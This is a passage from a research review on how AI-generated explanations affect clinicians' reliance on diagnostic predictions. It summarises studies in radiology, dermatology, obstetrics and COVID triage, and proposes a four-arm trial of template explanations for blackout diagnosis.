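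Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the prediction, and half saw the prediction first. Seeing it first raised the share of deferential physicians, with the largest increase (19 percentage points) when it came with a language model's explanation. Final accuracy did not differ between the two groups, though those who saw the prediction first got a chance to reconsider without it.

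### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Better explanations may increase over-reliance, because a wrong diagnosis with good reasons is harder to reject. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a test of this that Jiyoung Song's team published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from one of two language-model set-ups. GPT-5, given radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, which was given the images themselves.

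Higher-quality reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to about 42%. In one case, the language model misdiagnosed a benign-looking tumour of the lung's lining as a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer. Its reasons scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

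Song's team did not assign good and bad reasons at random. A language model probably writes better reasons for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis fits the images fairly well, and readers might find such a diagnosis convincing even without the reasons. The odds ratio may therefore overstate the effect of the reasons.

In an earlier experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists to assess 80 X-rays each. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: a suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Written explanations without a heat map led to significant over-reliance, and adding the heat map reduced it. Showing both was the most useful format overall.

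Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. This was separate from whether the suggestion was right, and the two interacted:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation contains many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | Convinces people of a correct finding | Confuses people and lowers their accuracy |
| Suggestion wrong | Misleads people into agreeing | Reveals that something is wrong |

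In one example, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave a highly rated explanation, and participants agreed with the suggestion more than they did without an explanation. In another, it wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helped them notice the mistake. A program had generated each explanation to fit the suggested finding, so the explanations always supported the suggestion.

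*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested SHAP values on a task closer to the blackout system's, using patient data instead of images. The tool it studied, CORONET, recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three healthcare professionals assessed five invented patients with only the recommendation and a risk score, then five others with two extra charts. One chart showed the SHAP values, and the other showed where the patient fell among earlier patients, along with those patients' outcomes.

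In each set, the tool wrongly recommended discharge for one patient who needed admission because of recent cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation without the charts, and 11 followed it with them. The explanation may have helped, but a difference of four people between two different patients is weak evidence. Everyone also saw the charts second, when they had more practice with the tool.

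The professionals took a median of 38 seconds to agree with the tool when they had the charts, compared with 48 seconds without them. Practice could also explain this difference. If the charts caused it, some people may have used them as a reason to stop checking.

SHAP values could not have shown the cause of either error, because CORONET does not account for cancer emergencies. A template has the same limitation, but a developer could add a fixed sentence listing what the model does not account for.

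### Confidence and accuracy

An explanation can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data.

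| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The model's estimate greatly reduced the clinicians' error, but the further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. Clinicians' confidence rose significantly with the estimate and again with the explanations, although the second increase was tiny. The explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by following it more closely.

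Nicolson and colleagues counted relying on the model as appropriate if its estimate had a smaller error than the clinician's own, and as over-reliance if the error was larger. Appropriate decisions made up 65.8% of the total without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. This definition suits numerical estimates, where the model is never exactly right and the clinician can be closer.

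Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model in 49% of cases before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, and the others tended to get worse. Nicolson and colleagues did not find that participants' age, experience or earlier opinions predicted who would benefit.

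Other studies have found the same gap between confidence and accuracy among experts. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that explains its recommended insulin doses with an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with the system, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment led by Susanne Gaube in which marks on chest X-rays improved the accuracy of non-radiologists. Radiologists became more confident but not significantly more accurate.

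An explanation may add little even when the prediction itself clearly helps clinicians. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

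The dermatology experiment was more encouraging. Among primary care physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without the model and 0.49 with a language model's explanation. Xu and colleagues think the physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about it. Among lay people, the same kind of explanation weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the model was wrong. Correlation is a limited measure, though, because it can be high even if everyone is overconfident by the same amount.

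### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the differences. Novices have more to gain from correct advice but are less able to check it. Lay people in the dermatology experiment used the explanation to form an opinion, whereas physicians could compare it with a diagnosis they already had in mind. But experts also followed wrong advice. Radiologists followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of GPT-4's lists, and about half of the professionals who used CORONET accepted a dangerous discharge.

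The task affects whether an experiment can detect harm from wrong advice. On a task with two possible answers, accuracy falls when wrong advice leads someone to abandon the correct one. If there are hundreds of possible answers and few people find the right one, wrong advice can replace one mistake with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Diagnosing a blackout, with three main candidates, is closer to the two-answer task.

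How the explanation is produced also matters. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, and whenever its step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, the reasoning also contained errors, which a radiologist could in principle spot. In the dermatology and chest X-ray experiments, a program wrote the text to support a prediction that was already fixed. Such text presents only the case for that prediction, so correct details in it are not evidence that the prediction is right.

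Finally, the average effect of an explanation depends on how often the advice is wrong. For lay people judging moles, a language model's explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of a correct prediction and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one, compared with showing only the model's confidence. If these effects stayed constant, the explanation would improve average accuracy whenever the model was right in more than about 58% of cases:

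$$4.8\,p>6.5\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>0.58$$

The model was right in 83% of cases, so the explanation helped overall if every error counts equally. But if each extra mistake after wrong advice did five times as much harm as each extra correct answer did good, the model would have to be right in about 87% of cases for the explanation to help, and at 83% it would do more harm than good. That could happen in a clinic where wrong advice mainly leads people to miss cancers.

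Experiments that include only correct advice can't detect this trade-off, because the most persuasive explanation will always look best. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for instance, excluded wrong advice to keep a pilot study short. Most of the language-model experiments used GPT-4 or closely related models, which make more mistakes than the best models of late 2026. With a more accurate model, persuasive text would help more on average, but it would be no safer when the model is wrong.

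### What carries over to templated arguments

Hardly any of these experiments tested template sentences built from attributions, and none gave clinicians a counterfactual, so the effect sizes don't carry over to those kinds of explanation. A short, repetitive template sentence may persuade less than a language model's fluent paragraph. It also gives a physician fewer steps to check, so the gain from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably predict the effect of a sentence with two findings.

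In the chest X-ray study, Kayser and colleagues' participants were misled when an explanation's premises were true but the diagnosis was wrong. The results suggest that the blackout templates could mislead in the same way. The templates fill their slots with facts about the patient, so the premises will often be true even when the predicted diagnosis is wrong. For example, "Because the limbs went limp and the face turned pale, the most likely diagnosis is syncope" could be accurate about a patient with epilepsy in everything but the diagnosis.

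The replacement rule could make the danger worse by removing odd reasons that might lead a physician to notice a wrong prediction. But odd reasons can also make physicians doubt a correct prediction, as explanations with many errors did in the X-ray experiment. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model is wrong and on whether its wrong predictions tend to have odder reasons than its correct ones. He et al. similarly built medical knowledge into the calculation of their insulin explanations, so the gain among junior clinicians doesn't show how unfiltered attributions would perform.

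Exclusion arguments need particular caution because of how radiologists responded to GPT-4's lists. The risk may be smaller for blackouts, which have few common causes beyond the model's three diagnoses, but a sentence such as "The model covers only these three diagnoses" would remind physicians of the rarer causes.

### A trial of the templates

Finding out whether the templates improve decisions would take a direct trial, because physicians' ratings and faithfulness tests don't measure this. Emergency doctors and general practitioners would be better participants than the specialists in the blackout study, who had little room to improve. The cases should come from patients with a first blackout whose diagnosis later became clear and whose data weren't used to train the model.

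Each physician would read a case, give a probability for each of the three diagnoses, and only then see the model's prediction. After that, they could revise their probabilities. This order protects their independent judgement and shows how accurate they were without help. The researchers would randomly assign each physician to one of four groups:

| Group | Shown after the first diagnosis |
|---|---|
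| Prediction only | The model's probability for each diagnosis |
| Model's reasons | The same, plus an attribution sentence with the two highest-ranked features |
| Filtered reasons | The same, plus an attribution sentence after the replacement rule |
| Random reasons | The same, plus a sentence in the same form with two randomly chosen findings |

Every group would see the same cases and predictions, which would avoid the main weakness of the radiology experiment. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the sentence helps. Comparing the second and third would show how the replacement rule affects decisions, especially when the prediction is wrong. If random findings worked as well as the model's reasons, any benefit would come from the sentence's persuasive form, not from information about the model. A larger trial could add groups for counterfactual and exclusion sentences.

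The researchers would report how often physicians switched to the predicted diagnosis, how often their final diagnosis was right, and how often they followed a wrong prediction. They could score the physicians' probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each diagnosis and the truth (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not). A physician who gives syncope 80%, epilepsy 15% and a psychogenic seizure 5% scores 0.065 if the patient has syncope and 1.365 if the patient has epilepsy. Lower scores are better, so the measure penalises confident mistakes. Because it combines accuracy with confidence, the researchers should also check whether diagnoses that physicians consider 80% likely are right about 80% of the time.

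The need to measure over-reliance determines the trial's size, because only wrong predictions provide data on it. Suppose physicians follow 30% of wrong predictions without an explanatory sentence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change to 20%, the trial would need about 290 decisions on wrong predictions in each group. Wardrope's questionnaire model was wrong for about a quarter of patients with a first blackout. At that rate, a physician who assessed 20 cases would see five wrong predictions, so each of the four groups would need 58 physicians, for a total of 232. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar.

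The trial could be smaller if it included more wrong predictions. If half were wrong, 29 physicians per group would provide the same number of decisions about wrong predictions, but they might soon learn to distrust the system and stop behaving as they would in a clinic. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how much extra over-reliance they would accept for a given gain in accuracy, because they could well find both.
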